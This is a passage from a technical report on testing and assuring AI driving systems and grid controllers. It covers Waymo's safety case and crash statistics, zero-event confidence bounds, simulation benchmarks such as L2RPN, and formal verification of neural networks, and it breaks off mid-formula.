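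Reviewing a neural network's code line by line shows little because the code mostly performs routine arithmetic. The network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, and reading them would not tell a reviewer whether a car will brake for a cyclist in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore includes the data and the training process in the safety work. For example, developers are expected to set requirements for a dataset and check that it meets them. Good data management makes errors less likely but cannot show that none remain.

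Developers therefore need tests of behaviour as well. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose two that an outside tester could run without seeing inside the software. One resembles a driving test and puts the vehicle through known situations, such as another car cutting in. The other estimates the vehicle's crash rate from simulated traffic in which dangerous events occur more often than in real life. If the simulator makes a certain dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times more common, the tester counts each resulting crash as one-thousandth of a crash. This method greatly reduces the amount of simulated driving needed, but the estimate is accurate only if the simulator models human driving accurately.

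Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This supports testing everyday driving as well as responses to rare emergencies. It does not show that ordinary conditions are especially risky, because most driving takes place in them.

Two perception systems with the same average accuracy could differ in safety, because some errors can raise the risk of a collision more than others. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulations of automated vehicles crossing a junction without traffic lights, including 9,661 in which the vehicles received false information. Missed vehicles, phantom objects and delayed information were among the errors that significantly raised the odds of a collision. One kind of drift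 in the perceived scene brought vehicles closer together without significantly increasing collisions. The study simulated only one junction, so it does not show how much each error would matter elsewhere.

### A safety-case fragment for road works

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that, on city streets with a limit of 35 miles per hour, its vehicles enter road works only when they can drive through without unreasonable risk. It first has to know how early a vehicle must recognise the works. At 35 miles per hour a car covers 15.6 metres a second. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs

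15.6 × 0.5 + 15.6² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 49 metres

to stop. The company might add a margin and require recognition at 60 metres. Part of its argument could then look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle recognises road works at least 60 metres away | Tests at 600 sites, by day and night | A parked lorry hides the signs |
| It finds the open lane and a surface it can drive on | Simulations with missing or misplaced cones, and trials on a closed track | Wet concrete looks like dry road |
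| It obeys workers who direct traffic | Staged trials with hand signals | A worker waves to another driver, and the vehicle responds |
| If it cannot find a safe route, it stops clear of traffic and asks for remote assistance | Tests with blocked sensors and no mobile connection | A network failure strands many vehicles at once |

Even if the vehicle recognised the works at all 600 test sites, the company could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 0.5% of such sites (3 ÷ 600). A fleet that met 1,000 such sites a day might still miss five of them. This calculation holds only if the test sites resemble those the fleet will meet.

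The claims also depend on one another more than they appear to in the table. A vehicle that does not recognise the road works may never look for a worker's signals or request help, so one error could defeat all four claims. The company could add a separate safeguard that slows the vehicle whenever its sensors detect objects in a lane that the map shows as clear. It could also keep its vehicles away from road works, but they would still have to recognise the works to avoid them.

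### Waymo's safety case and independent review

Waymo has published the method behind its safety case, though not the full case. Favarò and colleagues divide hazards into architectural ones (such as a blind spot between sensors), behavioural ones (such as driving too close to a cyclist) and operational ones (such as a malicious person getting into the car). Waymo argues that each acceptance criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. Its template also has columns for the limitations of each argument and for alternatives the company rejected, which are useful because people who write a safety case can easily collect only the evidence that supports it.

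*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a release. One compares predicted collision rates with a human benchmark. Another tests how well the system avoids collisions that other people provoke. Waymo has used a model of a sober, attentive driver as the reference for this test. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often vehicles stop improperly or become stranded.

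The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on the fleet's mileage or a city-by-city introduction.

Waymo combines the twelve results by judgement, because Favarò and colleagues do not think all the risks can currently be expressed as a single figure. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole system. Waymo's position is understandable, since nobody has a reliable way to add a cybersecurity weakness to a collision rate. But the 2025 paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the criteria are or how the board weighs a poor result on one criterion against good results on the others.

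*Independent Audits of Waymo's Safety Case and Remote Assistance Programs* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that its safety-case programme follows an industry consortium's best practice and satisfies ISO 15026-2, a standard for this kind of argument. The audit is evidence that Waymo manages its safety case in an orderly way, but it is much weaker evidence about how safely the cars drive because, by Waymo's description, it covered the company's processes.

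In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman describes a Waymo car that could not cope with a road closure during a grass fire near San Francisco, so a police officer had to get in and move it. UL 4600 has mentioned wildfires since its first edition in 2020, and Koopman argues that Waymo should have foreseen the problem. He also says that companies usually offer little public evidence that they have fixed such faults, and that they answer complaints about blocked streets by pointing to the lives they expect to save. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers cause many of the same problems, but his case for publishing evidence of repairs still holds, because outsiders could then check whether a fault had been fixed.

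Koopman is sceptical of reviewers whose careers depend on the outcome of the review. The strictest of ISO 26262's four levels of independence requires a reviewer from outside the department that produced the work. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman argues that such a reviewer may still fear dismissal or hold stock options that would lose value if a launch slipped. UL 4600 goes further by requiring reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and show that they are competent, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that they may still work for the company. Waymo separates the people who write its safety case from those who run its safety methods, and adds another internal reviewer to check for bias. This should catch many mistakes, but it does not remove the financial pressure Koopman describes.

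Independent review also achieves little if managers can ignore the result. Koopman proposes that companies require a favourable independent assessment before each release, so that managers who want to meet a deadline have a reason to help the system pass. Waymo's published process leaves the final decision to its Safety Board and describes no veto for the independent reviewers.

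## Judging from crash data whether a driverless fleet is safe enough

A safety case is a prediction of how a fleet will behave, and the fleet's crash record later shows whether the prediction was right. The basic comparison is between the fleet's crashes per mile and those of human drivers. Crash counts alone can mislead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but crashes per million miles have been falling.

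Crash rates per mile may still not show whether a fleet is safe enough. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet may not have driven far enough to estimate their rate reliably, and analysts who count crashes differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same reports.

### The zero-event bound

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. Its true death rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, set this probability to 5% and solve for r:

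e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Analysts say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one death more than 95% of the time. The earlier estimate for missed road works used the same bound, which applies to any event that has not yet happened.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the bound in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to ask how far a fleet must drive to match human drivers. Americans were then dying at a rate of 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet without a single death would need

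3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

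Mistakes with this formula can reverse a conclusion. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the upper limit on the death rate after 7.14 million miles without a death at roughly 0.42 per 100 million miles, which would be below the human rate. The correct limit is 3 ÷ 7.14 million, or 42 per 100 million miles. That is nearly 40 times the human rate, so a record of that length is almost no evidence about the fleet's death rate.

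### What Waymo's mileage can establish

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, excluding freeways. The counts below follow from its published rates and percentages. The intervals account only for random variation in Waymo's own crash count.

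| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance alone cannot plausibly explain these differences. The figure for serious crashes is based on only three events, but even the smallest reduction in its interval is 85%. More data on human drivers would hardly narrow the intervals, because nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes.

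Results for single cities need more care. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so it lists a 100% reduction for each, but the zero-event bound shows that the strength of this evidence differs greatly between the cities.

| City | Waymo's miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Highest rate that fits Waymo's record, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
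| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 158% |

Waymo's crash record in Los Angeles is good evidence of a large improvement over human drivers, but its record in Atlanta does not rule out that it is more dangerous than they are.

It is still unclear whether Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, and the company says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in four of Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo had been in one, the upper limit on its estimated rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate. If it had been in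 two, the limit would be 2.3, which is above the human rate, and the comparison would be inconclusive.

The judgment therefore depends on a single crash, which another driver might cause. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. A crash like this counts against Waymo in a comparison that ignores fault.

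### Who has measured Waymo's safety

Much of the published evidence comes from Waymo and its partners. Kusano and colleagues, who are Waymo researchers, compared the company's crash reports with police records in two peer-reviewed papers, a 2024 paper covering 7.1 million miles and a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million. The later paper separated crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

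Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims instead, comparing Waymo's with those of human drivers from the same postcodes. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). Using claims avoids having to decide which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. However, these claims were for harm to third parties, so they are a weaker guide to crashes for which nobody held Waymo liable.

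The most useful outside check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They began with 1,692 reports that companies filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, incidents with the car under manual control and events that were not really crashes, which left 736 incidents with a usable description.

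For each of these crashes, three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. If no two of them agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo without a human driver.

| Study | Miles | Measure | Reduction, with 95% interval where available |
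|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| | | Injury crashes | 80% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% (about 77–95%) |
| | | Injury claims | 92% (about 71–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% (60–75%) |
| | | Injury crashes | 81% (68–89%) |

The agreement on injuries is reassuring because the researchers used different methods, but their data share a source. Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo for the mileage and on descriptions the companies wrote themselves.

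*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows how such descriptions can influence a reader. Jang had a large language model classify crashes from the companies' text. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way. People reading the same text might make similar mistakes, although a misleading account of who hit whom would not change the total number of crashes.

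Estimates for rare types of crash remain uncertain even in the independent study. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos collided with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. In Waymo's later and larger dataset, the rate of crashes that injured cyclists was 86% below the human rate.

### Choices that change the result

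The comparison with human drivers depends most on whether minor crashes are counted. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact, and Teoh and colleagues' data include 372 such reports from driverless Waymos on public roads. Dividing all of them by 50 million miles gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate of 4.06. Counting only the 64 that a person would or might have reported gives 1.28, or 68% below the human rate. Excluding those that a person only might have reported would make the reduction 88%.

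The first of these figures is unfair to Waymo, since few drivers report a scratched bumper to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles by less than one mile per hour.

Human drivers also fail to report crashes they should. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Removing this correction would lower the human rate from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%.

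Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile. The benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27, but they averaged the whole urban area and did not correct for under-reporting.

Matching the districts is reasonable, but a fivefold difference between benchmarks needs to be examined. A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 with the human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues report across all their cities. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, though the periods and cities are not identical.

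The reduction also depends on the type of crash in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes but 76% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the smaller reduction, which is plausible because injury crashes are harder to leave out of the records than minor ones.

Analysts must also use the same unit for the fleet and for human drivers. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. American drivers have about 1.9 crashes per million miles, which involve about 3.3 vehicles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 rather than 3.3 would make its fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

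Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, which might explain some of their advantage. Di Lillo and colleagues tested this by comparing them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than this does not by itself make a fleet safe. Comparing Waymo with this benchmark does show what happens when a Waymo replaces an average driver. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding but harder to produce, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

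Empty cars also bias injury comparisons in favor of driverless fleets. A Waymo on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to injure, and 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved empty cars. For driverless vehicles in general, Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference between automated and human driving in how often a crash causes injury. They cannot explain all of Waymo's advantage, because Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys, and airbags deploy in empty cars too.

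### New software, new cities and freeways

Waymo combines miles driven by many versions of its software, so the older miles are imperfect evidence about the current version. Waymo points out that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the data by version would leave too few crashes in each group.

Subtracting Waymo's figures to March 2026 from those to June isolates the most recent 50.7 million miles. Each set of figures implies a total of about three serious crashes, so the newest quarter seems to have added none. The zero-event bound then puts the recent rate below 0.06 serious crashes per million miles, compared with about 0.2 for human drivers. This result is provisional because Waymo needs police reports to confirm serious injuries, and some reports on recent crashes may not have arrived.

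Insurers have to estimate the risk in cities where a fleet has never driven. Jang's pricing study uses credibility theory, which combines a city's own record with the average for all cities. The weight given to the city's own record ranges from 0, which ignores it, to 1, which relies on it entirely. Jang calculated weights between 0.12 and 0.46 using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities.

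Estimates for even the established cities thus relied more on the overall average than on each city's own record. A low weight on the local record can mean that it contains little data or that cities differ little, and four cities are too few to tell which with much confidence. A new city has no record of its own. Jang estimates that a method that borrows evidence from the most similar cities would show a detectable advantage only after about twelve deployments.

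None of the five areas in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so the results cannot show how its cars would perform in a Boston winter. The comparison also excludes freeways, where higher speeds can make a mistake much more serious, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes is no reason to assume that Waymo's freeway service is equally safe.

### The Mcity test

Waiting for road data exposes the public to the system that needs testing. Liu and colleagues instead tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. They used the driving test and simulated traffic described earlier.

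The driving test covered 14 skills. The researchers ran every situation three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill. Autoware passed six, including following another car and obeying traffic lights. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, and collided in 71% of runs when an oncoming vehicle entered its lane. It also failed unprotected left turns, although only 3% of those runs ended in a collision. A failed skill can therefore mean either occasional or frequent collisions.

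In simulated traffic, Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, compared with three times per million miles for human drivers in Michigan. The researchers first checked that their simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones, then ran about 3,500 laps of a virtual course. One fault made Autoware get stuck, but only when another car entered a small roundabout at a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

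These simulations were probably easier for Autoware than real driving, because the researchers gave it the exact position of every object instead of making it rely on cameras and other sensors. The results show that such tests can find dangerous behaviour without years of crash data, but they are not evidence about Waymo, whose software is quite different.

Liu and colleagues also put a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software through ten cases on the physical track, with a robotic dummy car and a dummy child. It passed all ten. With so few trials, the exact zero-event bound on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A car that failed one such case in four would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. They intended the test only as a demonstration of the method.

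### The evidence for Tesla and Chinese operators

No other company publishes driverless mileage in enough detail to repeat the Waymo studies. American operators must report crashes to NHTSA, but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted ten police-reportable crashes by Zoox but could not calculate a crash rate without mileage. They want NHTSA to require operators to report mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised driving.

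Tesla claims more than 10 million autonomous miles. Even if all of them had been driverless, they would be too few to show that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. With no serious crashes over 10 million miles, the upper limit on the serious-crash rate would be 0.3 per million miles, above Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21. A large reduction in ordinary injury crashes would be easy to detect if Tesla published its miles and crashes by city, because human drivers would have about 38 over the same distance at Waymo's benchmark rate.

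Jang's study compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven vehicles have, which doesn't require mileage data. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. Driverless vehicles also had a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes, and in rear-end collisions they were usually the vehicle in front. But Waymo accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes, so the pattern may not hold for Tesla. A company's vehicles could also have an encouraging mix of crashes and still crash too often.

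Crash counts are missing for the Chinese fleets. Baidu's 190 million fully driverless kilometres (about 118 million miles) would be enough to judge injuries and probably serious injuries. But there appears to be no public study comparing its crashes, or those of Pony.ai or WeRide, with those of human drivers in the same cities, and distance alone does not show how safely a fleet drives.

### A good average and a repeated fault

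California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly entered closed road works. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that Waymo has long defended itself by citing its 95% reduction in serious crashes. Both the ban and the statistic can be justified.

This is partly because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and partly because crash data record only collisions. A car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crashes, which slightly lowers the average crash rate. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance may not appear in the figures either. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

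A dangerous habit can also cause crashes without spoiling the average. Suppose every car in a fleet makes the same mistake once in 100,000 miles, and one mistake in 1,000 seriously injures someone. This adds

(1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 serious crash per 100 million miles,

or 0.01 per million. Waymo's current rate is also about 0.01, so the mistake would double it to 0.02. The fleet would still be about 90% safer than human drivers at 0.21, yet half of its serious crashes would come from one fault that engineers might be able to correct.

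Waymo replies that the average determines how many people get hurt. When it was driving 4 million miles a week, it estimated that it prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days. It also called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that the latest road-works incident had caused no collisions or injuries. After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued that people should judge the technology by millions of miles of data rather than a viral video, Smart Cities Dive reported.

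This is a strong argument against removing the whole fleet, since many of the trips would go back to human drivers, who crash more often. But it does little to justify tolerating a known fault, because correcting the fault would keep the benefits and prevent further harm. In line with this distinction, California's order stopped Waymo's driverless freeway trips but allowed the service on city streets to continue.

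## Testing AI controllers for grids and industrial plants

A taxi fleet can build up a crash record because it has thousands of cars and most of their mistakes do little harm. A grid controller has one grid, and a serious mistake could black out a region. Suppose conventional control allows one major blackout every 20 years. By the zero-event bound, an AI controller would need

3 × 20 = 60 years

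without a major blackout to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis completes 60 vehicle-years in less than six days.

People would not accept blackouts in exchange for better data on AI grid controllers. Ismael Arciniegas Rueda, a RAND economist and former energy executive, warns that people don't understand how much of life would stop if the grid failed. Industrial plants are usually easier to test safely, because engineers can shut most of them down and can often try new equipment with water before introducing hazardous chemicals. But plants differ so much that a controller's good record at one is weak evidence of how it will perform at another.

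### From old records to limited authority

Engineers can test an AI controller in a sequence that exposes the real grid or plant to as little risk as possible.

| Stage | What engineers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | Feed old measurements to the controller and compare its choices with what operators did | How the grid would have responded to a different choice |
| Simulation | Let the controller act on a computer model | Anything the model leaves out, such as a relay with the wrong settings |
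| Hardware in the loop | Connect real relays and controllers to a simulator running in real time | Interactions among thousands of devices, since a laboratory holds only a few |
| Running alongside operators | Give the controller live data and record its choices without carrying them out | The results of its own actions, and emergencies that don't occur during the trial |
| Limited authority | Let it control a few devices within tight limits | Effects that appear only when it controls many |

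Replaying recorded data becomes misleading as soon as the controller disagrees with the operator. If the operator opened one line at five o'clock and the controller would have opened another, every later measurement comes from a grid that the controller would not have produced. Running the controller alongside operators has the same weakness. A controller that lets a battery run down slightly every hour may look harmless for months because the operator keeps recharging it.

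In *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), Idaho National Laboratory asks organisations to check that they are ready before implementing AI and to choose safeguards according to the consequences of failure. California's grid operator has an early prototype, still advisory, that uses a large language model to help process requests for planned maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan say in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the expected benefits depend on meeting performance targets. The December 2025 guidance on operational technology also calls for testing, but each testing stage in the table can cover only a small share of the situations a grid might face.

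### Too many cases to test

A grid with 1,000 lines, transformers and generators can lose one of them in 1,000 ways, which are the cases that the N-1 criterion covers. The number of possible double losses is

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500.

Demand and generation change constantly, so a tester might want to check each pair in every hour of a year:

499,500 × 8,760 ≈ 4.4 billion cases.

If a conventional solver needs 10 milliseconds to calculate the flows in each case, one processor would take about a day for the single losses and 1.4 years for the double losses. A thousand processors could finish the double losses in half a day.

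Testing a controller takes much longer because each action changes what happens next. Following each case for one hour at five-minute intervals requires 12 decisions. If the controller simulates 200 options before each decision, the test needs about 10 trillion calculations, or more than three years on the same thousand processors. The test would still leave out accidents like the 2003 blackout, in which three other high-voltage lines in Ohio failed before the Sammis–Star line disconnected.

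Faster simulators help with testing. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build AI models that calculate power flows at least ten times faster than conventional software. As with GridFM, engineers can recheck suspicious cases with conventional software, but they would still miss a dangerous case that the fast model wrongly labels as harmless.

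### Learning to Run a Power Network

The best-known public tests of AI grid control are the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which the French transmission operator RTE launched in 2019. Competitors submit an agent, a program that reads the state of a simulated grid every five minutes and chooses an action. Since 2020, the competitions have used RTE's open-source simulator Grid2Op, which recalculates the flow on every line after each action and disconnects any line that stays overloaded too long. The run ends in a blackout if the grid can no longer supply all its customers.

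Agents mainly act by connecting or disconnecting lines and rearranging substations. Each simulated substation has two busbars, the conductors that join lines, generators and customers. Moving some of these connections to the second busbar splits the substation in two and sends power along different routes. This can relieve an overloaded line without paying a power station to change its output.

The number of possible arrangements doubles with each added connection. Seven connections can each go to either busbar, which gives 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, or 64 if mirror images count as one. Counted the second way, seventeen connections give 65,536. Simulating them all at 10 milliseconds each would take about 11 minutes, but the agent has to act every five minutes.

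*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes the first competition, which used a standard test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Agents earned points for keeping spare capacity on the lines. A line carrying a share *s* of its maximum current contributed 1 − *s*² points, or zero if it was overloaded. Reducing a line's load from 90% to 80% therefore earned an extra 0.17 points, but reducing it from 30% to 20% earned only 0.05. An agent that caused or failed to stop a cascading failure lost all its points for that scenario.

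The best agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. However, the organisers included no unexpected equipment failures, because these would often have made such a small grid impossible to save. A high score was therefore no evidence that an agent could meet the N-1 criterion.

The organisers made the competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020 much harder. In the robustness track, an automated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, agents faced mixes of renewable and conventional power that they had not seen in training. Each agent had to run the grid for 24 separate weeks. An immediate blackout scored −100, matching an agent that did nothing scored 0, and completing a week scored 80. Nobody earned any of the last 20 points, which were for reducing operating costs.

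| Track | Substations | Winning score | Second place | Weeks that no agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 36 | 59.26 | 46.89 | 9 of 24 |
| Adaptability | 118 | 51.06 | 49.32 | 7 of 24 |

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that a team from Baidu won both tracks of the competition. Agents received partial credit for surviving longer before a blackout, so the average scores don't show how often the winning agent failed. In the robustness track, it blacked out the grid in at least nine of the 24 weeks. The organisers had chosen the weeks to cover a range of problems, so this is not an estimate of its failure rate on a real grid. They judged that two of the nine weeks were nearly impossible with the permitted actions, but that switching alone might have prevented four of the blackouts.

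Testing with the opponent revealed a weakness that had not shown up in earlier tests. An agent Baidu had built for a competition without an opponent scored 58.21 without one and only 19.10 with one. Baidu's newer agent, which had trained against the opponent, scored 71.21 without it and 61.05 with it. The two agents also differed in other ways, so training against the opponent may not explain the whole improvement.

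One December week shows why Marot and colleagues recommended using such agents as assistants. After the opponent cut a major line at six in the morning, Baidu's agent kept the grid running by taking 20 actions in four hours, in combinations that human operators would find hard to work out. It failed after a later attack that the organisers thought a human could probably have handled. That opinion is uncertain, because the same paper lists this week as one of the two that looked nearly impossible.

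Learning also contributed less than the winning scores might suggest. The runner-up in the adaptability track used a simple set of expert rules and simulated about 200 possible actions, yet finished less than two points behind Baidu. All of the top ten agents in each track simulated their actions before choosing one. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a survey, reports that the second- and third-placed agents in the 2022 competition used no learning at all. These results support using conventional control as the benchmark rather than an agent that does nothing, which is a low standard.

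The 2021 competition added a test of whether agents could detect when they needed human help. Agents earned points for raising an alarm shortly before a blackout and identifying the right part of the grid. A limit on alarms discouraged agents from raising them constantly.

Even when they include an opponent, the competitions are less strict than real grid operation. Van der Sar and colleagues note that the basic rules do not enforce the N-1 criterion, which real operators typically follow. An L2RPN agent can therefore receive full credit for a week in which the grid was often one failure away from collapse. Testers could correct this by simulating the loss of each component in turn after every action and deducting points whenever a loss would cause an overload.

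### Newer benchmarks

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a more demanding successor designed with help from grid operators, has 39 tasks on grids of up to 118 substations. An agent has to keep the grid running for a month, and some versions of the tasks set explicit safety limits. Common learning methods struggled, but they improved greatly when the researchers added simple operating rules, such as doing nothing while no line is close to its limit. The researchers note that engineers disagree about how often real equipment can switch without wearing out, so a strategy that works in the simulator could damage a substation.

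Real grids usually have several control centres, each with incomplete information about its neighbours. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this by dividing control of switching on the 118-substation grid among 11 agents. In some versions, an agent sees little beyond the substations it controls. Current methods struggled in these tests too.

Much research still uses small grids or short tests. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) returns to the 14-substation grid and reserves about 100 scenarios of 28 days each for testing, or about 7.7 years in total. If an agent completed all of them, the zero-event bound would show only that it causes fewer than one blackout every 2.6 years in similar conditions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses a larger grid but limits each run to 200 five-minute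 steps, or less than 17 hours.

### Changed grids and corrupted readings

A controller may also fail because the grid has changed since its training. In the 2020 adaptability track, agents trained on grids with 10–30% renewable energy, and some test weeks had 32%. All the agents failed in seven weeks, each with either 27% or 32% renewable energy. Three of those weeks began with so many overloads that they were probably impossible, so the results are only moderate evidence that the unfamiliar energy mix caused the failures.

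Changes in a grid's layout can be harder to handle than changes in demand. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes GENCO, a neural network that calculates the state of a grid. Researchers tested it with up to 20 components out of service, and its results fitted the laws of physics about three times better than results from simplified "DC" software. This is a modest standard, since DC software ignores voltage changes and part of the power flow to save time. Performing well on a completely new layout without further training is still an open problem. A utility that adds a substation should therefore repeat its tests on the new layout, even if the controller has not changed.

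Every agent in L2RPN received complete and accurate readings, so the results do not show how agents would handle faulty sensors. Control-room software can catch many single errors by checking whether the numbers add up. Suppose two lines bring 100 and 50 megawatts into a substation that supplies 150 megawatts to a town. If a broken sensor reports 70 instead of 100, the reported total of 120 no longer matches the town's 150. But if an attacker also changes the town's reading to 120, the numbers add up again, and an AI controller would treat the first line as having 30 megawatts more spare capacity than it has.

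Testers can look for this problem by giving the controller corrupted readings from a simulated grid and judging its actions by the true flows. They should include frozen, delayed and missing readings as well as deliberately falsified ones, because a controller that copes with an obvious gap in the data may still act on a plausible reading that is ten minutes old.

### Proving a limit on a neural network's errors

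Simulation can find a bad error but cannot show that a worse one doesn't exist. Formal verification proves an upper limit on the error over a whole range of inputs. Researchers have mostly applied it to neural networks that approximate optimal power flow, the least-cost calculation used for dispatch.

Many of these networks consist of simple units that turn an input *x* into an output *y* = max(0, *x*). If *x* always lies between a negative number *L* and a positive number *U*, a verifier can replace the unit with four conditions:

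*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *x*, *y* ≤ *Uz* and *y* ≤ *x* − *L*(1 − *z*),

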